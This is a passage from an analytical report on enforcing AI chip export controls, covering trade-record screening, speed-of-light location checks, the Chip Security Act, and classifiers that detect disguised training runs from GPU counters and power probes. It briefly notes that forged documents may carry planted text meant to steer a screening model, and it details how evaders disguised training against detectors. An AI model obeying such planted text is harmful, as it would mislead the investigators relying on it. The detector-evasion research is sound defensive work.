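CSIS made a stronger case that BIS had too few staff to follow up the leads. Even with poor tools, analysts were finding more suspect companies than the staff could inspect, so the proposal also asked for 48 more enforcement positions and $18.4 million a year to go with them. BIS has since added about that many positions, but they enlarged the enforcement unit by only a fifth, while the tools were supposed to increase the analysts' output at least fivefold. If the inspectors are already busy, most of the extra leads will have to wait.

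A bureau in that position would benefit more from a better ranking than from a longer list. In a useful trial, analysts would choose 50 companies for inspection in their usual way and the software would choose another 50. Inspectors would visit all of them without knowing who had chosen which, and BIS would compare what they found in each group. The trial would take perhaps a few months of inspectors' time and would show whether the software reduces their work or adds to it.

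### Where records mislead

The largest gap is in third countries. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur who sends servers on to another buyer files papers with Malaysian customs, if with anyone, and BIS sees them only if Malaysia shares them. Some company registers publish shareholders' names for a small fee, while others publish little beyond the name of a local agent. The graph is therefore missing data in the places a smuggler would choose. When a company's owner is missing from the data, software should report the owner as unknown rather than treat the company as innocent, so that the exporter can refuse to ship until the buyer supplies proof of who owns it.

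CSIS found signs that traders supplied Russia with controlled electronics by labelling them as uncontrolled goods, or by buying finished products and stripping them for parts. A search for controlled items will miss both kinds of shipment.

Common names cause the opposite error, a false match. Nearly 300,000 people in China are named Zhang Wei, so an alert on that name is worthless without a birth date or an identity number, which many registers withhold. Such alerts delay honest buyers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, has customers who passed background checks and now face "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the November rule. Rudometkin also worries that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". A screening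 model that learned to treat Malaysian addresses as suspicious would automatically have the same effect.

Language models have made forgery easier. A front company once needed some effort to invent a plausible history. It can now generate a website, staff profiles, three years of invoices and an engineering plan for a data centre in an afternoon, all consistent with one another. Investigators used to take consistency as a good sign, but they can no longer give it much weight. Records that the buyer did not write, such as an electricity contract that the utility confirms or a lease that the landlord confirms, still have some value as evidence. A forger can also plant text in a document to steer the model that reads it, so a screening agent must treat everything in a suspect's file as evidence and never as an instruction.

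### Timing a reply from the chip

A location check avoids the paperwork. The method preferred in most proposals relies on the speed of light and a secret key inside the chip. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the estimate of chip smuggling into China, explains it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, using the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia.

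A "landmark server", which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number that it cannot have seen before. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The server checks the signature, which only that key could have produced, and notes how long the reply took. The chip's distance d from the server then has an upper limit:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Here t is the time between sending the number and receiving the reply, and v is the speed of the signal. The division by two is there because the signal travels both ways. Light covers about 200,000 km a second in optical fibre, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km and the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. It is usually much closer, since cables seldom run straight and the chip needs time to sign. (Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km a second, so a cautious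 inspector would allow 1,500 km.)

With the server in Kuala Lumpur, either limit rules out all of mainland China. Even the island of Hainan is about 1,900 km away. Neither limit rules out Singapore, so an enforcer who needs to know which country a chip is in can use several servers and look for the area within range of all of them.

The method can never narrow that area to a single building. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Twenty miles of fibre adds only a third of a millisecond to a round trip, and a busy network can easily add as much. Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city with many of the country's new data centres, is about 15 miles from the centre of Singapore, so the method could not reliably show which side of the border a chip was on. This hardly matters for keeping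 chips out of China, but it does matter to an inspector who wants to know which of two neighbouring data centres has them.

Network congestion, indirect routing or a busy chip can delay a reply, but no reply can travel faster than light. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the key is nearby. A slow reply does not show that the chip has moved, since the delay may have another cause. A missing reply is also ambiguous, because the chip may be in Shenzhen or may be in storage in Penang with a broken fan.

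Even a quick reply shows only where the key is, and the key may no longer be in the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract the key, and a different device could then answer in the chip's place. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, which are harder to copy than a key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests, which provide little evidence about whether two chips among hundreds of thousands might look alike.

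Delay-based location checks also work only when a chip is switched on. IAPS points out that they reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when a smuggler would redirect them. The enforcer has to rely on shipping records during those weeks, and should treat a chip as missing if it has not come online by a reasonable date.

Location also does not show who is using the chip. A Chinese-owned company can rent chips that have never left the Malaysian data centre named on their licence, and those chips will pass every location check. To enforce the remote-access rule, BIS needs to get the data centre's customer records and run the same ownership search on those customers that it would run on a buyer.

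### Choosing which sites to inspect

A missed reply has many innocent causes, so it is mainly useful for deciding where to inspect. IAPS suggests using delay checks as a first line of detection and following up anomalies with video or a visit. With a large fleet, inspectors need a way to sort the anomalies. If 1 per cent of 100,000 properly located chips miss a check in one week because of repairs or network faults, inspectors will have 1,000 false alarms to explain.

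Anomaly detection reduces that number by considering chips together. A repair silences a few chips in a building for a few days, and a power cut silences all of them for hours. A more worrying pattern would be 40 servers from one consignment that stopped responding on the same day and were still silent a month later. A model can learn the usual patterns from the fleet's history without any confirmed smuggling cases, which is an advantage over a model that screens trade records. It can also use the ownership graph to rank a silent group with an unknown owner above one at a well-known university.

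Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less intrusive source of data, in which neighbouring systems regularly check that they are still together. An enforcer would learn that a machine had left its group without learning where the group was. This would expose the theft of a few servers from a large installation but miss a whole installation that moved at once. The alleged smuggling schemes involved hundreds of servers, so the group would have to be larger than a typical consignment for the checks to detect such a scheme.

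Ranking sites by how suspicious they look could help inspectors find more of those that supply smugglers. Suppose 500 foreign sites hold controlled chips, 10 of them have passed some on to smugglers, and inspectors can visit 50 sites a year. If they choose at random, they can expect to visit one of the 10. If they instead visit the 50 sites that a model ranks as most suspicious, and those include half of the 10, they will visit five. Inspectors should still choose a few sites at random every year. Otherwise they will learn nothing about the sites the model ranks as safe, and an operator who works out how the ranking is done will never get a visit.

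### The Chip Security Act

No US law yet requires exported chips to have any such check, but the Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move in July to add it to the annual defence bill with two other measures, one on chip sales and one on chipmaking equipment.

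Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the measures on 3 December 2026 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, but negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December.

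The version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered to the House in June would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. The three main options differ a good deal in what an enforcer would learn from them:

| Option | What it establishes | Main weakness |
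|---|---|---|
| Periodic inspection or inventory on site | The chips were in the building on that day | It takes staff, and an operator can prepare for a predictable visit |
| Periodic attestation by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another firm that Commerce considers reliable | A company with continuous control of the chips vouches for all of them | It depends on that company's honesty and records |
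| Ping-based check through a landmark server | The chip's key is within a certain distance | It works only while the chip is on, and does not identify the user |

Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an operator could move incriminating hardware before the auditors arrive. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the point is sound. Commerce could address it with regulations that require some inspections at short notice.

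Under the June version, Commerce would have 210 days to report to Congress, 270 to propose regulations and a year to put them in force. If the bill becomes law this month, the basic mechanisms will be mandatory around December 2027. An assessment of stronger mechanisms would be due within two years of enactment. Commerce would then have two more years to require them, so they could become mandatory in late 2030. The bill's first version allowed 180 days for the basic mechanisms.

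The reporting requirement also became looser between March and June. The committee's text, which Rehman quotes, required the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. Under Huizenga's text, the rule "may include" that duty. Failed checks are the most useful signal in the system, because a location check can confirm that a chip is where it should be but can rarely show that it is somewhere else. If nobody has to report failed checks, BIS will hear mainly about chips that are in the right place.

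Commerce would also be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining delay checks with such a central register. Without one, BIS could not easily notice that a chip had never reported.

The June text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or any physical change to the hardware, which addresses some fears about built-in backdoors. It also does not cover chips inside the United States, and it lets Commerce waive the requirements if they put American companies at an undue disadvantage.

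IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Staff would cost more. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects BIS to need 10 more employees under the committee's version of the bill, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write regulations, handle licence applications, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. CBO also expects "very few" additional people or companies to face penalties.

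### Whether tracking is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill and once designed chips as a physicist, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's own staff had responded to the idea of tracking chips with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster said they "never put anything in writing", and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

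This account relies on one lawmaker's memory of private conversations, and that lawmaker sponsors the bill, but it fits with other evidence. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology for tracking chips was available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, says that Nvidia has described software-based location checks as "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already run on H100 chips.

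The trade associations also want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before any mandate. The Action Fund calls this a catch-22, since nobody will deploy the checks globally until a law or a large customer requires them. That is partly fair, but the associations have a point about the limits of a prototype. A demonstration on a few cooperative machines proves that the timing works, but it doesn't show how many honest data centres would fail the check each week because of firewalls, repairs or poor connections. Those failures will determine how much work inspectors have. Introducing the checks in stages, starting with the countries where BIS sees the highest risk of diversion, would show how common the failures are without waiting for a global trial. The June text allows this by letting requirements vary by region.

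Nvidia has since begun something like that trial itself. Its Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor the health and verify the identity of their chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location from server telemetry and communication delays. In October 2026 Nvidia would not say directly whether the tool could help prevent smuggling, and dismissed diversion as "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power that China already has. On 30 November, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, and presented this as a way to combat smuggling.

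That announcement makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible for customers who cooperate. It is still unclear how well they work against operators who don't. Customers run Fleet Intelligence themselves and use it to prepare for BIS audits, so the companies under suspicion are the first to hold the readings. Signed reports from the chip make the readings harder to falsify, but according to an Nvidia statement relayed by Voltgrid News, Fleet Intelligence supports these reports only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which are newer than the H100 and H200 chips in the known smuggling cases. Well-resourced adversaries might also make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

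The tool's coverage is also limited. Nvidia says it monitors more than 100,000 chips, fewer than Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 alone. Customers have so far chosen whether to install it, and smugglers had no reason to. Even if the tool has found no diversion among the chips it monitors, that is therefore weak evidence about diversion elsewhere.

Making the tool a condition of sale changes this, because the seller can then learn something about a buyer from a refusal. Rudometkin told Martin that International Computer Concepts would gladly adopt it if that helped customers get approval for chips. An honest reseller benefits from accepting the tool, while a front company has to refuse it or find a way to cheat. But Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not given a start date, named the chip models it will cover or explained what will happen to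 operators that decline. If those operators can still buy chips, the tool will mostly track companies that would have accepted it without the requirement.

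## Recognising AI training from a chip's own counters

To apply the training thresholds and the recommender-system exemption, an enforcer needs to know what a chip is computing, but a location check can confirm only that the chip is in the right data centre. The enforcer could ask to see a customer's code and data, but companies guard both closely. It could instead infer the type of job from physical signs, such as the chip's power draw and how it changes from second to second.

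### How training differs from inference

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To answer a request, the chip runs a forward pass, in which it puts each token through the model's layers one after another. This takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Training begins with the same forward pass. The chip then compares the model's prediction with the correct token and works back through the layers to find out how each weight contributed to the error. In this backward pass, every layer needs two calculations, each about as large as the forward one. One shows how to change the layer's own weights, and the other gives the error to pass to the layer before it. For a model with N weights, the totals are therefore roughly:

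inference: 2 × N FLOP per token

training: 6 × N FLOP per token

A model with 100 billion weights needs about 600 billion FLOP per training token, so it reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

A monitor cannot apply this three-to-one ratio directly, because it can measure how hard a chip is working but not how many tokens the chip has processed. A chip fully busy with inference may draw as much power as one that is training, but process three times as many tokens.

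Fixed limits on how busy a chip is don't separate training from inference either. The Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States* describes a monitoring tool for computing clusters that uses such limits and puts training in the same class as large-scale inference. A more refined test uses arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory. Training has a high intensity and writing an answer one token at a time has a low one, but reading a long prompt looks much like training because the chip processes many tokens at once. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested 286 difficult cases of AI work other than training on an H100, and 101 fell within the range for training.

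Patterns over time are more useful. Training repeats the same step many thousands of times: a forward pass, a backward pass, and an update of the weights. During the update the chip mostly moves data and does little arithmetic, so its power draw dips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used an external power probe and found that this update distinguished training most clearly. Inference for the public is less regular because the load depends on when people send requests and how long the answers are.

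### A classifier that reads nine counters

Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that advocates limits on large training runs, and Tajdari is at the University of Virginia. Their study, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, tests how well a workload classifier can detect training from readings that Nvidia chips already provide through the Nvidia Management Library (NVML).

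The classifier uses nine counters, read once a second. They measure how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and how much data enters and leaves the chip over its link to the rest of the computer. Reading them does not measurably slow the job, and none of them contains any of the model's weights or data.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, for a total of about 117 GPU-hours:

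| Type of work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training, undisguised | 446 | Image classifiers, language models of up to 70 billion weights |
| Training, disguised | 421 | Training made to look like inference or non-AI work |
| Inference | 352 | Chatbots, speech recognition, image generation |
| Other | 185 | Scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering, idle chips |

The software cuts each recording into overlapping windows. A 30-second window contains 270 readings, from which the software calculates 166 features. Most are simple statistics, such as the average and spread of each counter. Others describe rhythm. One of these is autocorrelation, which measures how closely a signal resembles itself k seconds later:

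r(k) = Σ (x_t − m)(x_{t+k} − m) / Σ (x_t − m)²

Here x_t is the reading at second t, and m is the average over the window. If each training step takes ten seconds, the power draw rises and falls every ten seconds, so r(10) is high. Other features track whether memory use climbs and then levels off, as it does when a training job starts.

A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies the window. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, learned from a different random sample of labelled windows. The forest combines the trees' outputs into a probability that the chip is training. A simpler method that only adds up weighted features reached 89.8 per cent accuracy, which means much of the useful information is in combinations of features.

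The version of the classifier meant for deployment works in two stages. The first uses every feature to classify the job as AI or not. If the job is AI, the second distinguishes training from inference without using absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed. Excluding these levels keeps the classifier from merely memorising how much power a particular chip uses for a particular model, and an evader gains less by imitating the levels of an inference chip.

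Across all runs, the classifier was right for 98.2 per cent of windows. It detected 98.9 per cent of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others. Shortening the windows to five seconds barely changed the accuracy. A day contains 2,880 30-second windows, so at that rate a chip that did no training would be flagged dozens of times a day, and a single flag would not justify action. Of the windows flagged in the study, 97.4 per cent were training, but more than 60 per cent of the runs were training runs. That share would fall sharply in a data centre where training is rare.

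Enforcers will often encounter chips that are missing from their training data, so Rahman and Tajdari also tested each of the nine chip models with a classifier trained only on the other eight. Accuracy was 100 per cent on eight of the nine, and above 99 per cent on the B200. This is better than the 98.2 per cent for the whole set, probably because the training data included most of the same programs running on other chips. The test therefore shows that the classifier works on new hardware, but is weaker evidence that it works on new hardware running new kinds of work. Variety in the training data also mattered. Classifiers trained on a single consumer chip were often less than 50 per cent accurate on data-centre chips, while those trained on a single data-centre chip stayed above 90 per cent on other data-centre chips.

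### Five rounds of detector against evader

Training is harder to recognise when someone is disguising it. To study this case, Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which they designed new ways of hiding training, tried them on the current classifier, and then retrained it with examples of the new methods. They ended up with 20 families of hiding methods.

They also ran an unseen-strategy test for each family. The classifier learned from ordinary work and from the other methods of that round and earlier ones, but not from the family under test. The ranges below run from the hardest method to the easiest:

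| Round | New ways of hiding | Detected before retraining | Detected after retraining | Detected in unseen-strategy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, imitating non-AI work | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Disguising training as inference | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | Combinations of earlier methods | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
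| 4, several chips | Spreading a disguised job over several chips | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | White-box adversary, who knows how the detector works | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

The column of 100s is the least relevant to a regulator, because the defender in the experiment received labelled examples of every new method as soon as the evader had used it. A real enforcer has to wait for a confirmed case of evasion, and until then its results will be closer to those in the "before retraining" column. A new method could therefore evade detection for months, even if the classifier could learn to recognise it in an afternoon.

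An enforcer can shorten that period by inventing disguises itself. In round 3, the existing classifier caught only about half of the disguised training. After it was trained on related disguises, it caught at least 87 per cent, even for the disguise left out of its training data. Examples of one disguise evidently help the classifier detect similar ones.

The lowest result in the unseen-strategy test rose from 59 per cent in round 1 to 98 per cent for single chips in round 4. This rise may not mean that the defender was gradually winning, because the classifier had very few disguises to learn from in round 1 and many more by round 4. The later methods may also have resembled the earlier ones, since the same team designed them all. In round 5, when the evader could study the classifier, the lowest result fell to 43 per cent.

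Average detection in the unseen-strategy tests was 95.2 per cent for the 18 strategy families that did not use knowledge of the classifier, and 92.2 per cent for all 20. Gargiulo and Kulp give the average as 98.2 per cent, but that is the accuracy over the whole set of runs. These averages count every family equally, while an evader would choose the one that works best. Five of the 20 families had average detection below 90 per cent, so the averages overstate how well the classifier would detect a competent evader.

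The hardest family, at 43 per cent, combined knowledge of the classifier with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. LoRA's updates are small, and the evader hid them among a lot of ordinary inference. Because LoRA normally adapts an existing model, this gap matters less for detecting frontier models trained from scratch than for enforcing a law like California's, which counts later fine-tuning towards a model's total training compute.

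Even weak detection can deter developers from hiding training runs. In the earlier inspection game example, the chance of being caught had to exceed 25 per cent. If a regulator could read every developer's counters and caught 43 per cent of hidden runs, hiding a run would lose money on average. If it could read only half of the counters, the chance of being caught would fall to about 21 per cent and hiding a run would be profitable on average.

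### How much the evader will know

Rahman and Tajdari call the white-box case a "disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. The essay *Whitebox evasion is the baseline* argues instead that states that distrust each other would accept a detector only if both could inspect it, so under a treaty every evader would know how it works without stealing it.

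The essay's point about treaties is right, and it partly applies to national enforcement. A company that contests a fine might get to examine the detector in court, and Rahman and Tajdari have released their detector so that other researchers can attack it. A regulator could retrain the public version on private data, but it would be unwise to rely on that data staying private. The essay suggests publishing the method and keeping only the timing and selection of measurements secret, since a regulator can change those after a leak.

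The two sources also disagree about how far the slowdown from disguising training would deter evasion. Disguises slow training because the chip spends time on decoy work or sits idle. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that this makes evasion uneconomic at frontier scale. If a disguise halved the speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP that takes 32,000 H100s three months would take six months or need 64,000 chips, which would put off most companies. But the essay points out that a government or group with other motives "can pay and they can wait", and a developer content with a smaller model could tolerate the slowdown more easily.

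### Why jobs on several chips were harder to hide

Four of the 20 families spread a disguised training job over several chips. In tests on strategies it had not seen, the classifier detected 99.6 to 100 per cent of these jobs. This is the most encouraging result in the study, because large training runs always use many chips.

The chips in a training job have to coordinate. In the simplest arrangement, each chip holds a copy of the model and processes different text. After every step, the chips combine their results so that all copies receive the same update, and none can start the next step until this is done. If the model is too big for one chip, each chip stores part of it, and they also exchange weights during the step. The evader therefore has to disguise both the work on each chip and the coordination between chips.

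*LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of power recordings from fine-tuning and inference, measures this coordination to study how AI computing affects electricity supply. It divides the size of the change in the chips' combined power draw by the sum of the sizes of the individual chips' changes. If eight chips each draw 300 watts more at the same moment, the total rises by 2,400 watts and the ratio is 1. If four rise while the other four fall by about the same amount, the total hardly changes and the ratio is near 0. A monitor could use the same ratio to find chips that are working in step.

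Rahman and Tajdari say their classifier learned to recognise exchanges over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. But none of the nine counters measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier must have detected them indirectly, presumably from their effect on power and processor use. Nvidia's data-centre software provides NVLink counters, and a monitor that also read those would have more direct evidence.

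Inference on very large models also uses several chips that exchange data. The study included such jobs, with models of up to 671 billion weights, so the classifier was not just flagging every job that used more than one chip.

### What the experiments left out

The experiments used at most eight chips, all in one machine. A frontier training run uses thousands of machines, and the network between them behaves differently from the links inside each one. Rahman and Tajdari expect large-scale training to remain distinctive, because the chips need to communicate even more. That seems likely, but nobody has tested it against an evader who controls the whole cluster.

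The runs were also short, averaging less than three minutes each and totalling about 65 hours, while a large training run lasts for weeks. Longer recordings should help the detector catch a disguise that works only some of the time, because the disguise would have more chances to fail. They would not help against a disguise that fools the classifier in every window.

The evaders worked in PyTorch, a standard programming framework, rather than writing their own low-level code for the chip, as a well-funded developer could. The same two researchers designed both the evasion and the detection, so their disguises probably reflect what they thought the classifier might miss. An outside team with a prize for beating the classifier would provide a better test.

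The lawful work in the collection was limited too. Rahman and Tajdari list data processing, predictive analytics and inference for many simultaneous users among the gaps. The last of these, which commercial chatbots do all day, is one of the most common kinds of lawful work. The 3.06 per cent false-alarm rate comes from a collection without it, so the rate in a real data centre could be higher or lower.

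The study's training categories don't include reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and then learns from the ones that score well. Developers now use it heavily. Much of the computing goes into producing the answers, which is inference, and some developers do this on separate chips from the ones that update the weights. A reinforcement-learning run that nobody is trying to hide may therefore look much like training hidden among inference. An enforcer adding up a model's total computing under California's law would have to count both the answer generation and the weight updates, but a classifier that labels each chip separately could miss the answer generation.

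More data from large clusters would help with several of these problems. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a proposal for a shared public archive, argues that publicly funded projects could supply it, because they have the scale that independent researchers lack and can provide the labels that frontier companies won't. It suggests starting with Alps, a Swiss cluster of more than 10,000 Nvidia chips that researchers used to develop the open model Apertus. The proposal concedes that a voluntary archive would cover "exactly the parties nobody is worried about". Their recordings could still show what ordinary work at that scale looks like, which an enforcer needs to know to estimate false alarms.

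### Other studies of chip readings

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a 2026 workshop paper, also supports the claim that training leaves a recognisable pattern. Unlike Rahman and Tajdari's detector, its detector learned only from training runs, using the power patterns of Llama models as a reference and measuring how far other jobs were from them. Training runs of Qwen, a different family of language models, were close to the reference, while inference and the training of an image classifier were further away. BERT, an older type of language model, was near the boundary. The experiments used one chip and did not include disguised runs. A detector like this is better suited to confirming that a declared training run took place than to finding a hidden one, because a disguised run can escape detection just by looking different from the reference.

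*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) helps explain why power draw is informative. In nearly 3,000 runs on six Nvidia and AMD chips, power draw rose in a straight line with the share of the chip's computing capacity that training used, as long as computation was the bottleneck. But the line differed for each combination of chip, number format and batch size (the amount of data processed at once), so an enforcer who doesn't know the format and batch size can't work out the amount of computing from power draw alone.

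Inspectors can use more detailed counters to answer narrower questions. The *Wave* code published by sept-usc checks whether a model used for inference is at least, or at most, as large as its provider says, and its tests include claims that are wrong by a quarter. It reads counters for individual operations inside the chip, which is much more intrusive than reading NVML. Rahman and Tajdari put the extra running time at 1,200 to 5,300 per cent, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes. With that slowdown, inspectors could use such counters for spot checks but not for continuous monitoring.

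Gargiulo and Kulp reached two of the same conclusions as Rahman and Tajdari with their external probe. LoRA fine-tuning hidden among inference was the hardest disguise to detect, and an unfamiliar disguise made detection harder than an unfamiliar model did. Because the two teams used different instruments, the difficulty probably comes from the disguises rather than the measurements.

### Three conditions for trusting the counters

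All of these results assume the readings are real. When nobody interferes with them, they are fairly accurate. Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop chip's reported power with measurements from a smart plug at the wall, and for undisguised work each extra watt on the chip's counter corresponded to about 0.97 extra watts at the plug. But an operator who controls the computer can make the counter report any number, or replay a recording of last week's inference while the chip trains, and no classifier can detect the training from those false readings.

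Rahman and Tajdari say a regulator can rely on the classifier only if the hardware meets three conditions. First, the monitoring software must read the counters by a route that the operator cannot alter. Second, the chip must sign the readings with a key held in hardware, so that nobody can replace them on their way to the regulator. The signature should also cover a fresh random number, as in a location check, so that old readings cannot be reused. Third, the machine must prove that it is running the genuine monitoring software, because an operator could otherwise install a version that labels everything as inference.

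Each condition covers a gap that the others leave. A signature proves which chip sent a reading, but not that the reading is true, because the operator could falsify the number before the chip signs it. The signed reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence supports on the company's newest chips are therefore useful but do not meet all three conditions. Kimpson, Baker and Graham say in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that tamper-resistant ways of reading the counters do not yet exist.

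An honest cloud provider could use a classifier like this on its customers today, because an ordinary customer cannot tamper with the readings. A regulator that trusts the provider could then use the results. The protection against tampering is weaker if the customer rents whole machines and installs its own operating system.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that would remain reliable even if the operator controlled everything. They point out that an H100 has no sealed log, and that a privileged user can reset, forge or suppress its counters. Instead of reading the counters, their method times how long the chip takes to solve puzzles, because a chip busy with other work takes longer. In tests on an older Nvidia chip, the T4, running a small language model at the same time delayed the solutions moderately,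 and running a larger one delayed them more.

One of their puzzles tests whether the chip's memory is free. The inspector fills part of it with random data and then, at an unpredictable moment, asks for a calculation that needs all of that data. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for another job, fetching it back adds a delay of about S / B, where S is the amount of data and B is the speed of the link. Fetching 40 gigabytes over a link that carries 50 gigabytes a second would add 0.8 seconds, which is easy to notice.

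The puzzles show that a chip is busy, but not whether it is training or answering requests. Some use a lot of power. An operator might also send the puzzles to another chip to solve, though Monfared and colleagues designed them to make this slow or expensive. They describe the measurements as heuristic indicators rather than proof. An enforcer could use them to check that chips declared idle are idle, which doesn't require knowing what job a chip is running.

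Rahman's next project moves away from the chip's own readings and will surround six graphics cards with microphones, a thermal camera, magnetic sensors and a current probe. The funding request, Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, acknowledges that weaknesses in Nvidia's software and the operating system could let an evader insert false telemetry. The smart-plug comparison had already shown one advantage of measuring from outside. Some disguises made the computer's main processor work unusually hard, so the machine drew 180 to 230 watts more than the AI chip reported, compared with 68 to 80 watts more for ordinary AI and scientific work.

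## Measuring power outside the operator's control

Unlike the counters inside the machine, the smart plug in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment had the advantage that the operator's software never handled its readings. An operator can't falsify the readings of a sealed meter that an inspector has fitted to the power cable, because the meter measures the current directly. To change the reading, the operator has to change the work the chips do or install equipment between the chips and the meter. Both take time or money, so researchers report how much time or money hiding takes alongside the detection rate.

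An inspector could fit a meter anywhere from one chip's cable to the building's main supply. A meter close to the chip picks up fine detail of the computation, but a large cluster would need thousands of them. A single meter at the main supply covers the whole building but loses most of that detail. Two teams tested these extremes in autumn 2026.

### A probe on one chip

In September, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses the magnetic field of a changing current, around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They sampled the probe's output about 10 million times a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 ordinary recordings cover 17 open language models of 4 to 21 billion weights, each doing inference and three kinds of training, plus 25 non-AI jobs.

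Their classifier, a two-stage random forest like Rahman and Tajdari's, sorted these recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models missing from its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 55 per cent of the time.

The brief dip in power during the weight update revealed that a chip was training. An idle chip also draws little current, but its fluctuations are mostly fast, while those during an update are mostly slow. The depth of a dip and its frequencies together therefore identify an update. Accuracy was still 95 per cent at only 38,000 readings a second, so a slower, cheaper probe might be enough.

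Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of disguised training, using four disguises on all 17 models. The table gives 95 per cent intervals for the share of disguised training that the classifier detected:

| Disguise | Classifier trained on no disguises | Classifier trained on the other three disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the weight update | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the chip | 74–92% | 100% |
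| Mixing training with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing LoRA fine-tuning with decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same LoRA disguise, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The right-hand column shows the unseen-strategy test. LoRA's update takes up so little of the recording that five-second averages barely change. The added rule looks for a single deep dip with the right frequencies instead of using averages. Gargiulo and Kulp calibrated its threshold so that no lawful recording would trigger it, but on recordings kept out of the calibration, the rule raised the false-alarm rate by 0.6 percentage points for one version of the classifier and 2.5 for another.

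The 98 per cent figure is too high for a disguise that nobody has seen before. The classifier had no examples of the LoRA disguise, but the people who wrote the rule knew that it was getting through and what its updates looked like. An inspector who meets a new disguise should expect a figure closer to 48–88 per cent at first.

These results come from one chip in a laboratory, running one job at a time. Every training recording contained at least one complete weight update, because the researchers shortened any training step that would otherwise have taken more than five seconds. An inspector can't do this, and so would have to record for longer. The inference recordings covered only prompt processing, not the token-by-token generation of replies, so the false-alarm rate on a live chatbot service is unknown.

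### The rhythm of a whole building

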